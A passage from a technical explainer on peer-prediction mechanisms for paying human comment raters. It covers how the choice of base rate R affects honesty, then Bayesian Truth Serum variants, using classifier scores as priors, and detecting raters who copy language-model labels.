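If R for "offensive" is set at 0.05, a match on that label pays 20 times C, so even a rater who found nothing wrong with the comment can expect to earn more by calling it offensive. If R is set at 0.50, a match on either label pays the same, and everyone says "not offensive". In both cases, lying becomes more profitable once the other raters lie too. With C at three cents and R at 0.05, two raters who call everything offensive collect 60 cents each per comment, while honest raters under the correct R average four cents.

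R can be almost four times the true base rate before anyone lies, but only a third below it. With two labels, R can fall below the base rate by a fraction equal to the correlation between the raters' signals. If the correlation were 0.1 instead of one third, R would have to be between 0.09 and 0.19. A payer who is unsure of a rare label's base rate should therefore round the estimate up. About 320 honest labels would put the estimate between 0.067 and 0.133 nineteen times out of twenty, but obtaining honest labels is the problem the payments are meant to solve.

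Rounding R up can stop people reading even when the error is too small to make anyone lie. At R = 0.20, an honest reader averages 1.25C per comment and a rater who always clicks "not offensive" averages 1.125C, so reading earns an extra C/8 instead of C/3. To cover one cent of effort, the payer has to raise C from three cents to eight, which raises the average cost per comment from four cents to ten. The gain from reading is largest when R is exactly right, and an R of 0.08 also halves it.

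The base rate is right when it equals what the raters believe, which may not be the actual frequency. Suppose the raters come from a rougher forum and expect half of all comments to be offensive. With the same correlation, their posteriors are 0.33 and 0.67, so an R of 0.10 makes all of them say "offensive", even if exactly one comment in ten is offensive.

### Errors with more than two labels

With more labels, Faltings and colleagues give a bound that works for any pattern of errors. Take a rater who has seen x. The probability of x has grown by some factor, and the bound depends on how far that factor exceeds the factor for the closest rival label. They call the excess the gap of the self-prediction:

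δ(x) = min over y ≠ x of [Pr(x | x) / Pr(x)] × [Pr(y) / Pr(y | x)] − 1.

Now suppose that every figure in R is within a proportion ρ of the true prior. The worst case for honesty is that R(x) is too high by ρ, which shrinks the prize for x, while R(y) is too low by ρ, which inflates the prize for y. Honesty survives this if (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) < 1 + δ(x), which rearranges to

ρ < δ(x) / (2 + δ(x)).

The condition has to hold for every label, so the smallest gap sets the tolerance. In the offensive-comment example, the gap is 5 for "offensive" and 0.56 for "not offensive", which gives a tolerance of about 22 per cent, or an R between 0.078 and 0.122. The exact range is much wider, because the bound allows for both figures being 22 per cent out in opposite directions, which can't happen when one is 0.9 and they must add up to one.

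The tolerance can also be very small when raters learn little from each comment, so the payer must then know the base rate accurately. One example is the earlier rater who treats the base rate as a summary of twenty earlier readers and adds herself as the twenty-first. With base rates of 10 and 90 per cent, her gap for "not offensive" is only 1/18, and the bound allows errors of less than 3 per cent. The exact limits for "offensive" are 0.095 and 0.143.

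Occasionally a wrong R works better than the right one. *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2018) proves that if raters share a standard probabilistic model of how their signals arise, there is always some R that makes honesty strictly the best reply, although it may not be the base rate. In the earlier example, the base rates were 5 per cent for "threat", 15 for "insult" and 80 for "neither", and a rater who saw an insult did better to report a threat. If the payer uses 7, 15 and 78 per cent instead, she expects 0.45/0.15 = 3.0 for "insult" and 0.20/0.07 ≈ 2.9 for "threat", so she is honest. A rater who saw a threat expects 4.3 for "threat" and 4.0 for "insult", so she is honest too. But with "insult" at 15 per cent, the figure for "threat" has to lie between 6.7 and 7.5 per cent, and a payer can't calculate those limits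 without knowing the posteriors.

### Why no payment works for every prior

Jurca and Faltings (2011) prove in *Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions* that no formula can do without R if the raters submit only a label and honesty has to be strictly the best reply. Their proof constructs two raters who start from different priors, see different things and end up with the same beliefs.

Let both raters hold their beliefs as counts of imaginary earlier readers:

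- Ann starts with 2 readers who took offence and 4 who did not, so her prior for "offensive" is 1/3. She finds the comment offensive and adds herself, which makes the counts 3 and 4.
- Beth starts with 3 readers on each side, so her prior is 1/2. She finds the comment inoffensive and adds herself, which also makes the counts 3 and 4.

Each now gives her peer a 3/7 chance of having seen offence. A payment can depend on the rater's label, the peer's label and anything public, but not on a prior that the payer doesn't know. Ann therefore expects the same payment as Beth for saying "offensive", and the same payment as Beth for saying "not offensive". If "offensive" pays better, Beth lies, and if "not offensive" pays better, Ann lies. If both labels pay the same, neither rater has a strict reason to be honest, as under a flat fee.

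Jurca and Faltings do this for any number of labels, using Dirichlet priors, which behave like these counts. Both raters' beliefs are self-predicting, which is the condition that makes the Peer Truth Serum work, so requiring that condition doesn't help. Faltings and colleagues add that paying different people by different formulas helps only if the payer knows who holds which prior.

The Peer Truth Serum avoids this problem only because the payer knows R. Its cutoff between the two answers is R, which is 1/3 if the raters are like Ann and 1/2 if they are like Beth, so a belief of 3/7 leads to an honest report in both cases. Plain agreement pay avoids the problem by excluding raters like Ann, who think their peer probably disagrees with them. A payer who doesn't know R and can't exclude such raters has to collect something besides the label, compare reports across several items, or accept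 that some reports won't be honest.

### Lies that correct the tally

A payment scheme can accept some lies and still be useful. Suppose many visitors rate one website as suitable for all, for teenagers or for adults. They arrive in small groups, and each visitor rates the site once. After each group, the payer publishes the running tally and uses it as R. The payer knows nothing at first, so the tally starts with ten imaginary ratings of each kind, which gives each a share of one third. Before looking closely, the visitors expect 50 per cent of ratings to be "all", 40 per cent "teenagers" and 10 per cent "adults", as in an example by Faltings and colleagues. Assume they are right, and that each visitor gives her own impression a weight of one fifth when she revises this belief.

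A visitor who sees adult content now expects her peer to say "all" with probability 0.40, "teenagers" with 0.32 and "adults" with 0.28. Her estimate for "adults" has almost tripled, but every match pays 3 while the tally is even. She therefore expects to earn 1.20 by reporting "all", 0.96 by reporting "teenagers" and 0.84 by honestly reporting "adults", so she reports "all". Visitors who see the other two kinds of content still earn the most by reporting honestly.

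The false reports push the tally in the right direction. About 60 per cent of visitors now say "all", 40 per cent say "teenagers" and nobody says "adults". After ten ratings the tally is about 16, 14 and 10, or 40, 35 and 25 per cent. A visitor who sees adult content and expects a peer to rate honestly can then earn 0.40/0.40 = 1.00 for "all", 0.32/0.35 = 0.91 for "teenagers" and 0.28/0.25 = 1.12 for the honest answer, "adults". Honesty is the best reply again, although the published figure for "adults" is still two and a half times what visitors believe. Honest ratings then move the tally towards 50, 40 and 10 per cent.

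Jurca and Faltings call such behaviour helpful reporting. It has two parts:

1. When the tally is close to the raters' prior, they report honestly.
2. When it is not, they may lie, but never by reporting a label whose share in the tally is already higher than they believe it should be.

They prove that the Peer Truth Serum, with the tally as R, has an equilibrium of this kind, but it also has others. In the example, visitors go back to honest answers only if they expect one another to do so, because the first visitor to say "adults" will match nobody as long as everyone else who sees adult content says "all".

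Lying can also take much less effort than in the cases above. Faltings and colleagues note that helpful lying often leads everyone to name the same under-represented label, whatever they saw and even if they didn't look. While the tally is even, visitors who all type "all" collect 3 each time. This too moves the tally towards their prior, but the payer learns only what visitors believed before they opened the website, which the payer could have learned by asking one of them.

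### When the tally reaches the truth

The example assumed that visitors' prior was right, but the general result requires only that it be informed. Faltings and colleagues call a prior informed if, for every label, the prior and the true share are both above or both below the tally. A prior of 10 per cent for "adults" meets this condition when the tally is 33 per cent and the true share is 5 per cent, because 10 and 5 are both below 33.

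Informed priors are enough to make the tally converge to the true shares. If the tally shows too many "adults" ratings, raters also believe there are too many, so none of them gives that rating falsely. New "adults" ratings are then all honest and arrive at the true rate, which brings the label's share down toward its true value. The same is true of every other label, so none can stay above its true share. Because the shares add up to one, none can stay below it either.

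Convergence fails if the tally sits between the truth and the raters' belief. If the true share of "adults" is 5 per cent, the tally is 7 and raters believe it is 10, they may start reporting "adults" falsely and push the tally away from the truth. Raters can't tell whether their belief or the tally is closer to the truth. Faltings and colleagues prove that no payment for labels alone can guarantee convergence for arbitrary priors, because raters whose beliefs are wrong enough will distort even a perfectly accurate tally. In practice, raters must update their beliefs to match the published figures once enough honest ratings have come in.

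With three or more labels, the raters also have to share a prior. Faltings and colleagues construct a case in which each rater has her own prior and wrongly thinks that everyone else believes the published tally and reports honestly. When the tally shows too few ratings for the middle label, "teenagers", people who see adult content report "teenagers". When it shows too many, people who see content for teenagers report "all". The "teenagers" share stays near the correct value while ratings shift from "adults" to "all", so the tally settles on too many "all" ratings and too few "adults" ratings. With two labels there is no middle label, and informed priors are enough even if they differ.

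Jurca and Faltings list two further drawbacks. Raters can collude, since the scheme pays for any match. The scheme also converges more slowly than an unpaid poll of honest people, because raters can learn only from rounds in which the others reported honestly. It suits a product or website that collects hundreds of ratings, but a comment that gets two labels has too few for its own tally to settle.

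### Finding a workable R by trial

With the method Radanovic and Faltings propose, raters don't have to learn from one another. With two labels, an R that is too low for "offensive" makes everyone say "offensive", a suitable R makes everyone honest, and an R that is too high makes everyone say "not offensive". The payer can't see who is honest, but can see how often raters disagree. In the offensive-comment example, honest pairs disagree on 12 per cent of comments, while pairs who follow their incentives at R = 0.05 or 0.50 never disagree.

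So the payer tries out several values of R on successive groups of raters and favours the ones that produce the most disagreement. This procedure is a standard solution to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Radanovic and Faltings prove that the expected number of dishonest reports then grows only with the logarithm of the number of raters, so their share of all reports approaches zero as the number of raters rises. They also prove that no method that collects only labels and relies on similarly limited knowledge can improve on that rate of growth.

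At least one of the values of R must fall in the honest range, so the payer needs a rough idea of how wide that range is. The method also assumes that a steady share of raters are careless and answer at random whatever R is, which looks fragile. If some value of R led people to stop reading and click at random, they would disagree on half the comments, and the payer would mistake this for unusually honest work.

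### Asking for a forecast as well

A payer can also get around the impossibility proof by asking raters for more than a label. Ann and Beth have the same posterior, but a payer who also learns what labels raters expect from one another can compare the actual labels with those expectations. Drazen Prelec proposed the best-known such method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, in 2004. Each rater gives a label and predicts what share of the others will give it. Part of her pay rewards an accurate prediction, and the rest rewards a label that turns out to be more common than the raters as a group predicted.

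Suppose a large crowd rates a comment that 40 per cent of readers find offensive. The raters who find it offensive predict that 40 per cent of the crowd will say "offensive", and the other raters predict 6.7 per cent. The geometric mean of these predictions is about 14 per cent. The actual share is almost three times that, so everyone who said "offensive" scores ln(0.40/0.137) ≈ 1.1. "Not offensive" made up 60 per cent of reports, compared with a predicted 78 per cent, and scores about −0.27. The minority answer scores higher because the majority expects far too few "offensive" reports, which pulls the group's prediction well below 40 per cent.

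The payer needs no prior, though the raters still have to share one. The main drawback, which Witkowski and Parkes (2014) point out in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, is that the guarantee holds only above a certain number of raters, and this number depends on the prior the payer doesn't know. In their example with three raters, a rater expects a total score of −0.45 for honesty and 0.30 for lying. The score also falls without limit when someone predicts 0 or 100 per cent and is wrong.

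Their robust version works with any number of raters from three upwards. For each rater, the payer does the following:

1. Take a second rater's prediction, say 6.7 per cent for "offensive".
2. Move it up if the first rater said "offensive" and down if she said "not offensive", by as much as the smaller of the prediction and its distance from 100 per cent. Here it becomes 13.3 per cent or 0.
3. Score the result against a third rater's label with the quadratic rule.
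4. Add a quadratic score for the first rater's own prediction.

Under the quadratic rule, the first rater wants the shifted figure nearer to her belief. If only contentious comments offend anyone, a rater who took offence puts the chance that the third rater will too at 40 per cent, which is nearer to 13.3 than to 0. If she didn't take offence and learns that the second rater didn't either, she puts it at about 4 per cent, which is nearer to 0. The argument resembles the one for the range of R, with the second rater's prediction in place of the base rate. Honesty is best when that prediction lies between the beliefs of the two kinds of rater.

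Scores stay between 0 and 2, so nobody has to pay a fine. But the payer needs three raters per comment instead of two, and each rater has to estimate a percentage every time. That could easily double the work for a comment that takes five seconds to read. The robust version also handles only two labels. A related method in the 2012 paper by Witkowski and Parkes doesn't require a common prior, but it asks each rater for a prediction both before and after she sees the item.

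### Correcting for raters' errors

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, ask raters for only a single label per comment and need only one bit of information about the prior. They assume that every comment has a true label, which raters perceive with some error. If the payer knew how often peers err, she could adjust a rater's pay so that, on average, it equals what the rater would have earned if the label had been compared with the truth.

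Let m be the share of truly offensive comments that a peer misses, and f the share of harmless ones that a peer wrongly flags. Let S₁ be what the rater's report would earn if the comment were truly offensive, and S₀ what it would earn if it were not. The surrogate score is

- ((1 − f)S₁ − mS₀) / (1 − m − f) if the peer says "offensive",
- ((1 − m)S₀ − fS₁) / (1 − m − f) if the peer says "not offensive".

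With m at 0.3 and f at 0.1, these come to 1.5S₁ − 0.5S₀ and 1.17S₀ − 0.17S₁. If the comment is truly offensive, the peer says so 70 per cent of the time, and the peer's errors cancel out in the average, which is 0.7(1.5S₁ − 0.5S₀) + 0.3(1.17S₀ − 0.17S₁) = S₁.

To estimate the error rates, the payer sends each comment to three raters and counts how often one, two and three of them say "offensive". If q is the share of comments that are truly offensive, the expected shares are

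- q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f for one given rater,
- q(1 − m)² + (1 − q)f² for two,
- q(1 − m)³ + (1 − q)f³ for three.

That gives three equations with three unknowns, but they have two solutions. The second swaps the names of the true labels, which makes the raters systematically wrong but fits the counts equally well. To choose between the solutions, the payer needs to know which true label is more common, so the method doesn't work if the two are equally common. A website can usually be confident that most of its comments are harmless.

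In the offensive-comment example, where a quarter of the comments are contentious, the three shares are 10, 4 and 1.6 per cent, which give q = 0.25, m = 0.6 and f = 0. Liu and Chen suggest rewarding a match with the truth by the reciprocal of the true label's share, so S₁ is 4 for "offensive" and S₀ is 1.33 for "not offensive". The surrogate payments are then 10 for matching on "offensive", 1.33 for matching on "not offensive", −2 for missing a peer's "offensive" and 0 for the other mismatch. Adding 2 whenever the peer says "offensive" leaves prizes of 12 and 1.33, a ratio of 9 to 1, which is the Peer Truth Serum again. The algebra gives the same result whenever m + f is below 1, with R equal to the share of each label among the peers' reports.

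The extra counting gives a stronger guarantee. Because the payer estimates the error rates from peers' actual reports, a rater does best by reporting honestly even if her peers do not, as long as the peers' reports carry some information and each rater treats all her comments alike. If everyone gives the same label, the estimates satisfy m + f = 1, and the payer can recognise this and pay nothing. On seven sets of human judgements, the scores ranked reports much as a comparison with the true answers did.

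The guarantee requires many raters and many comments, two labels, and error rates that are the same for every comment. The assumption that each comment has a true label matters most where opinions differ. In the example, the calculation classes a quarter of all comments as truly offensive and treats honest raters as overlooking most of them, although 60 per cent of readers don't object to any given one of those comments. Honest reporting still pays, but a website that removed comments based on these estimates would take down two and a half times as many as a single rater flags.

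## Using a classifier's confidence as the prior

So far, R has been the same for every comment on the website. Many websites run a classifier, a program trained on past labels that scores each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be offensive. The payer could use that score as the comment's R, so that a match on "offensive" pays C/0.4 for a comment scored 0.4 and C/0.025 for one scored 0.025.

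### Why one base rate is crude

In the earlier examples, a rater learns only whether a comment offended her. A real rater also notices whether it comes from an argument about an election or a thread about growing tomatoes. Even before she reads the comment closely, this context changes how she expects her peer to label it.

Suppose a fifth of the comments come from heated threads, where raters find 40 per cent of comments offensive, and the rest come from quiet threads, where they find 2.5 per cent offensive. Within each kind of thread, let the correlation between two raters' signals be 1/9. The overall base rate is still 10 per cent, and these figures reproduce the original table, including the 4 per cent of comments that offend both raters. The correlation of one third across the whole pool therefore comes mostly from a difference between threads that anyone can easily see.

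| Estimated chance that the peer saw offence | Heated thread | Quiet thread |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| After seeing offence | 0.47 | 0.133 |
| After seeing none | 0.36 | 0.022 |

If R is 0.10 everywhere, the cut-off for saying "offensive" is also 0.10, and in a heated thread a rater's estimate is above that whatever she thinks of the comment. When her peers are honest, a rater who looks only at the thread, calling everything in heated threads offensive and everything in quiet ones inoffensive, earns 1.67C per comment, while an honest reader earns 1.33C. The payer is rewarding raters for knowing which threads are heated, which the classifier could have identified for free, and gets false labels on 60 per cent of the comments in those threads.

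### A base rate for each comment

Suppose the classifier scores comments in heated threads at 0.40 and comments in quiet threads at 0.025, and the payer uses those scores as R. The arbitrage-free property of Faltings and colleagues then holds for each comment separately. A rater who knows only the score earns C on average if her peer is honest, whether she repeats the classifier's label, contradicts it or answers at random.

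To earn more than C, a rater has to know something that the score leaves out. Let s be the score and ρ the correlation between raters' signals among comments with that score. A rater who sees offence expects her peer to have seen it too with probability s + ρ(1 − s). If she sees none, she expects her peer to have seen offence with probability s(1 − ρ). Whatever the score, a lie then earns (1 − ρ)C on average and honest reading earns (1 + ρ)C. In the example, these are 0.89C and 1.11C.

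Reading is now worth C/9 to a rater instead of C/3, so the payer has to set C at nine cents to cover one cent of effort. An honest reader then earns an average of ten cents a comment instead of four. Paying four cents would have been enough only if raters couldn't tell the threads apart.

A very good classifier can remove the incentive. In one case that fits the original table, a quarter of comments are contentious and each rater independently has a 40 per cent chance of taking offence at one. A classifier that identified the contentious comments perfectly would score them at 0.4. Reading such a comment would then give a rater no further information about her peer's signal, so ρ would be zero and every report would earn C. The scheme requires raters' signals to carry some information about one another even once the score is known. If they don't, the payer can go back to a coarser R, but that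 helps only if reading is the easiest way for raters to learn what the classifier detects.

All of this is derived from theory, and no published experiment appears to have paid raters using a classifier's score as R. The closest work is a simulation, described by Faltings and colleagues, that paid owners of air-pollution sensors under an adapted Peer Truth Serum. Owners earned significantly more by reporting real measurements than by reporting a constant or repeating the current predictions.

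There is also some evidence that a model can predict how a crowd will divide over an item. *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024) estimated the spread of people's answers about images, starting from a prior that gave a model's prediction one third of the weight and a uniform prior two thirds. As answers came in, this estimate generally approached the observed spread faster than one that started from a uniform prior alone. The experiment tested how to combine labels, and nobody's pay depended on the prediction.

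### Calibrated to what raters say

The calculation works only if the score matches raters' behaviour. For example, among comments with a score of 0.4, 40 per cent of honest labels must be "offensive". Many classifiers predict something else, such as whether a comment really breaks the website's rules.

Suppose one comment in a thousand breaks the rules, and raters judge 98 per cent of comments correctly, both those that break the rules and those that don't. Raters will then flag about 2.1 per cent of comments, nearly all of them by mistake. Even if the classifier correctly gives each comment a 0.001 chance of breaking the rules, that probability is no use as a base rate, because if the payer uses it as R, someone who flags everything earns 21C.

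Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty*, describe a system at Meta, called Theodon, that estimates the pieces needed to convert one kind of score into the other. From raters' labels and a classifier's scores, it fits three smooth curves:

- θ(s), the share of items with score s that are truly violations,
- ψ(s), the share of those violations that a rater catches,
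- φ(s), the share of harmless items that a rater correctly passes.

The rate at which raters label items with score s as violations is then θψ + (1 − θ)(1 − φ), which is the figure R requires. Meta used the curves to measure how common violations were and how accurate its raters were, and the paper doesn't discuss using them to pay anyone.

The curves matter because raters' errors vary with the score. Nguyen and colleagues studied one rater who had labelled many film-review sentences as positive or negative. As the score rose, this rater caught more of the positive sentences but also mistook more of the negative ones for positive. A single pair of error rates would therefore give the wrong R at both ends of the scale. A payer who doesn't need to know the truth can fit raters' labels directly to the scores, but those labels have to be honest, as with any other estimate of a base rate.

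Calibration is not sufficient, either. A classifier that gave every comment a score of 0.10 could be perfectly calibrated over the whole pool, but using it would bring back the problems of a single base rate. The score also has to reflect anything raters can notice without effort, such as the topic, a swear word or the author's name. Otherwise, raters can earn more than C by reacting to those cues alone.

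### Showing or hiding the score

The payer also has to decide whether raters should see the score. The table compares three cases, all assuming that C is 1 and the peer is honest. The figures are an original calculation from the payment formula, not experimental results. In the first and third cases, the comment's score is 0.40. In the second, the rater doesn't know which kind of thread the comment comes from.

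| | Saw offence, says "offensive" | Saw offence, says "not offensive" | Saw none, says "offensive" | Saw none, says "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score shown and believed | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Score hidden but calibrated | 2.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.01 |
| Score shown, but rater believes 0.20 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.44 | 1.37 |

If the rater sees the score and believes it, her prior is R, and the usual argument for honesty applies.

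If the score is hidden, the rater can't tell how large the prize for a match will be, but she doesn't need to. Honesty pays better at each possible score, and therefore on average, however likely she thinks each score is. She does need to trust that the scores are calibrated. If she wrongly assumes that the payer uses 0.10 for every comment, she will call everything in heated threads offensive, as before. The payer should therefore explain the rule even if the score is hidden.

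In the third case, the rater sees a score of 0.40 but thinks the classifier overreacts to swearing and that the right figure is 0.20. Even if the comment offends her, she puts the chance that it offended her peer at only 0.29. That is below 0.40, so she answers "not offensive" whatever she saw. By the interval condition for two labels, she will be honest only if her own estimate before reading the comment is between 0.325 and 0.45. Outside that range, her label is a bet against the classifier and doesn't depend on her reaction to the comment. She may be slow to discover that she is wrong, because a mistaken bet still earns C, only a ninth of C less than she would earn by reading the comment and labelling it honestly.

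Hiding the score prevents most of these bets, although experienced raters may learn which sorts of comment the classifier gets wrong.

Showing raters the score can also change what they conclude. People tend to stay close to a figure or suggestion they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. An anchored rater still reports her honest opinion, but that opinion is no longer independent of the classifier's score.

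Suppose a comment scores 0.60 and a quarter of raters go along with the classifier and say "offensive". The others judge for themselves, and 60 per cent of them say "offensive", which brings the total to 70 per cent of all raters. Repeating the classifier's verdict then earns 0.70C/0.60 = 1.17C, while an honest reader earns only 1.08C if ρ is still 1/9 among the independent raters. The payer could raise R to 0.70 to remove the reward for copying, but would then be recording the classifier's influence as the crowd's opinion.

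Faltings and colleagues report a related bias in which paid workers' estimates drifted towards their own answers to earlier tasks, and report that a bonus for uncommon answers removed it. The result doesn't show that such a bonus would also remove a bias caused by a score on the screen.

A payer who wants to show scores can measure their effect by hiding them from some raters. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) ran such a comparison with 200 quotations. One group of annotators saw no suggestions. The others saw a language model's suggested labels as plain text, as text attributed to AI, or as pre-highlighted labels in the interface. A payer needs a group without suggestions in any case, because only its labels are safe for calibrating R.

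### Small errors at low scores

Suppose a comment has a score of 0.02, but 4 per cent of honest peers would call it offensive. A rater who always answers "offensive" on such comments earns an average of 0.04C/0.02 = 2C without reading them, while an honest reader earns only 1.24C if ρ is 1/9. Even a rater who saw nothing wrong puts the chance that her peer took offence at 0.036, which is above 0.02, so every rater expects to earn more by saying "offensive". If both raters do this, each earns 50C.

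The error is only two percentage points. If the score were 0.50 and the true rate 0.52, always saying "offensive" would earn only 1.04C. That payoff depends on the ratio of the true rate to the score, and when both are low, a small gap makes a large ratio. As with a single base rate, setting R too high does much less harm. With a score of 0.04 and a true rate of 0.02, always saying "not offensive" earns 1.02C, and honest reading still earns more.

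Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, is poor at detecting this problem. It sorts items into bins by score and averages the absolute gap between the predicted and actual shares. With up to three labels per item, Nguyen and colleagues reduced it from 0.23 for the raw classifier to 0.066 on film reviews, and from 0.18 to 0.041 on music clips. Even 0.041 is twice the score in the example. Some of the remaining error is probably sampling noise, because each film-review test spread about 1,000 sentences over 100 bins. They also measured calibration against the true labels, not against raters' answers.

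A payer who relies on low scores should check them separately. Estimating a rate of 2 per cent to within half a percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 3,000 labels on comments with similar scores.

A simpler safeguard is to set a minimum for R, say 0.05. On a comment that only 1 per cent of raters find offensive, a rater who takes offence puts the chance that her peer did too at 0.12. That is above the minimum, so she reports honestly. But reading such comments is then worth only about an eighth of what it would be with the correct R, so raters have less reason to make the effort.

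### Comments picked for review

A website rarely sends its raters a random sample of comments. Nguyen and colleagues explain that violations often make up less than 0.1 per cent of the content on a platform like Meta's, so a random sample that people could afford to label would contain very few. Meta therefore uses a classifier to select likely violations more often. (A different set of classifiers removes content automatically when a violation is nearly certain.)

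This gives the review queue a different base rate from the population. Suppose the classifier scores 10,000 of a website's million comments at 0.05 and the rest at 0.0005. Honest raters who read all the comments would flag about 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. If the website sends them 900 comments from the high-scoring group and 100 from the rest, they will flag about 45 of the thousand, or 4.5 per cent. With R set at the population's 0.1 per cent, a rater who flags the whole queue earns 45C per comment.

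The payer could calculate one base rate for the queue, but it would be wrong as soon as the mix of comments changed. For example, sending 500 comments from each group would lower it to about 2.5 per cent. With either mix, a single rate would also be far too low for some comments and far too high for others.

Using each comment's own score as R avoids this if the website selects on the score alone. The comments in the queue that score 0.05 are then a random sample of all comments that score 0.05, however many the website sends. If the website also adds comments that users have complained about, the sample is no longer random. Those comments are probably worse than others with the same score, so R is too low for them and flagging them without reading pays more than C. The payer then has to calibrate on the queue itself or include the complaints in the classifier's inputs.

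### The classifier as the peer

*Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction* (Liu and Chen, 2017) instead uses the classifier's prediction to replace the peer's label, so most items need only one rater.

As in their 2018 paper, each item has a true label, and all raters share the same rates of missed items, m, and wrongly flagged items, f, with m + f below 1. The payer can now also observe features of each item, such as the words of a comment. Each rater labels one item. The payer knows how common each true label is, but not m or f. For each rater, the payer does the following:

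1. Send a small random set of items to a second rater, and estimate m and f from how often the pairs agree and how often raters say "no".
2. Train a classifier on the other raters' labels, correcting for those errors. With enough data, it approaches the best available classifier for the true labels.
3. Pay the rater according to how her label compares with the classifier's prediction, again correcting for errors.

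Training a separate classifier for every rater would take a lot of compute, but two classifiers are enough. The payer splits the raters at random into two groups and scores each group with a classifier trained on the other.

Liu and Chen state that honesty is a strict equilibrium if there is enough data and the features predict the true label well enough. The best classifier has to be wrong on fewer than half of all items, and on no more than half of the items with each true label. Scaling up the payments also covers the cost of effort. If everyone gives the same label, the payer can again detect this from the estimated error rates, and switches to rewarding disagreement with another rater. Each rater then gains by giving a different label, so uniform labelling is not an equilibrium.

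These conditions seem too weak when one label is rare. Suppose 10 per cent of comments are truly offensive, raters miss 30 per cent of those and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the others, and the classifier is perfect. Out of every 100 comments, raters see offence in 16, of which 7 are truly offensive. A rater who sees offence therefore expects the classifier to agree with her with probability 0.44. If the payment treats the two labels symmetrically, correcting for errors changes the size of the gap in expected pay but not which label earns more, so she earns more by saying "not offensive". Plain agreement pay fails in the same way, and the published proof, which is a sketch, doesn't seem to rule this failure out. The larger reward for rare labels in Liu and Chen's 2018 paper would make honest reporting her best choice in this example.

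They also propose a simpler version that pays a fixed sum for matching the prediction, and it has the same weakness. The 2017 paper has no experiments.

Using the classifier as the peer also lets a rater who can run a similar classifier match the payer's prediction most of the time without reading the comment. Using it as R does not create this risk. Liu and Chen's model assumes that raters have only their own impressions, which was a natural assumption in 2017, but raters can now paste the comment into a language model.

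### Detecting raters who paste in a model's answers

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, try to detect such raters by scoring agreement between people after adjusting for the labels a language model would have given. They start from correlated agreement, a multi-task mechanism. In its two-label form, a rater gains a point when her label matches her peer's on the same item and loses a point when it matches the peer's label on a different item.

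This works badly when raters can copy a model. In the example with heated and quiet threads, suppose a language model labels every comment in heated threads offensive and every other comment inoffensive. An honest rater paired with an honest peer scores 0.06 per comment on average. A rater who pastes in the model's answers scores 0.12, because the model is better than she is at predicting which comments will offend people.

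The remedy is for the payer to ask a language model for labels too, and to compare items only within groups that received the same model label:

1. Take a comment that the payer's model called offensive, and give the rater a point if she and her peer agree on it.
2. Pick another comment that the model also called offensive, and deduct a point if the rater's label on the first comment matches the peer's label on the second.
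3. Do the same for comments that the model called inoffensive, and average over many such pairs.

A rater who copies the payer's model gives every comment in a group the same label, so her gains and losses cancel and she scores zero. The honest rater's average falls from 0.06 to 0.015, which is the part of her agreement that the model's labels don't explain. As when a score is used for R, raters earn only for information beyond the machine's. Conditioning on a model's label uses two groups instead of a separate figure for each comment, but the payer doesn't need a calibrated score.

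Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove two guarantees. The stronger one covers any kind of cheating, including forming an opinion and then mixing it with a model's answer. It requires the payer's model labels to account for nearly all the correlation that the cheaters' labels have with one another and with the truth. The weaker one covers raters who, on each item, either answer honestly or give a copied or random answer. It requires only that, after accounting for the payer's labels, two honest people's labels are more strongly correlated than a person's and a model's, or two models'.

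They tested these assumptions on two sets of real labels. The first had 3,459 social media comments about political news, each labelled by five workers for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. The second had 10,461 pairs of language-model answers, with preferences from two ordinary raters and two experts. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, supplied the machine labels.

The assumption behind the stronger guarantee failed. Even two independent sets of answers from one model stayed correlated after conditioning on a third set from the same model. The weaker assumption generally held when the payer and the cheater used the same model. On one task, before conditioning, GPT-4's labels were more strongly correlated with an expert's than two experts' labels were with each other. After conditioning on a separate set of GPT-4 labels, the correlation between the two experts was the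 stronger one.

The sets of labels don't record who cheated, so the researchers replaced some of the raters with simulated cheaters. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and others gave the most common label nine times out of ten. Each kind made up between 0 and 20 per cent of the raters. The table gives the probability, averaged over many mixtures, that a randomly chosen original rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.50 is what guessing would give.

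| Task | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Conditioned on GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preference between answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Conditioning made little difference on the three comment-labelling tasks but a large difference on the preference task. It helped more in unfavourable mixtures. In the worst tenth of mixtures on the preference task, ordinary correlated agreement scored at most 0.43, which is worse than guessing, compared with 0.77 for the conditioned version. When few raters copied a model, or each copied a different one, older statistical methods could do as well or better. In most cases, the conditioned version beat ordinary correlated agreement with machine labels for only half of the items.

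The experiment tested detection, not incentives, because nobody was paid according to these scores and the simulated cheaters didn't adapt to them. The copiers in the table also used the same model as the payer. If the payer doesn't know which model raters are using, Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest calculating a score for each likely model and taking the lowest. All five models are now old, and people could have less to add to a stronger one. On questions with a right answer, a model could even become so much better than people that their remaining agreement was mostly shared error, which the method would then reward.

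## How raters can agree without looking

Raters can match one another without reading, even without a language model. If each rater expects the others to say "offensive" every time, she does best to say it too, whatever the comment contains. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, call this an uninformative equilibrium because no report depends on what the rater saw.

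In the offensive-comment example, with R fixed at 0.10 and C at 1, the Peer Truth Serum has three such equilibria:

- Everyone says "offensive", and each rater earns 10 per comment.
- Everyone says "not offensive", and each earns 1.11.
- Everyone answers at random, saying "offensive" one time in ten, and each earns 1 on average.

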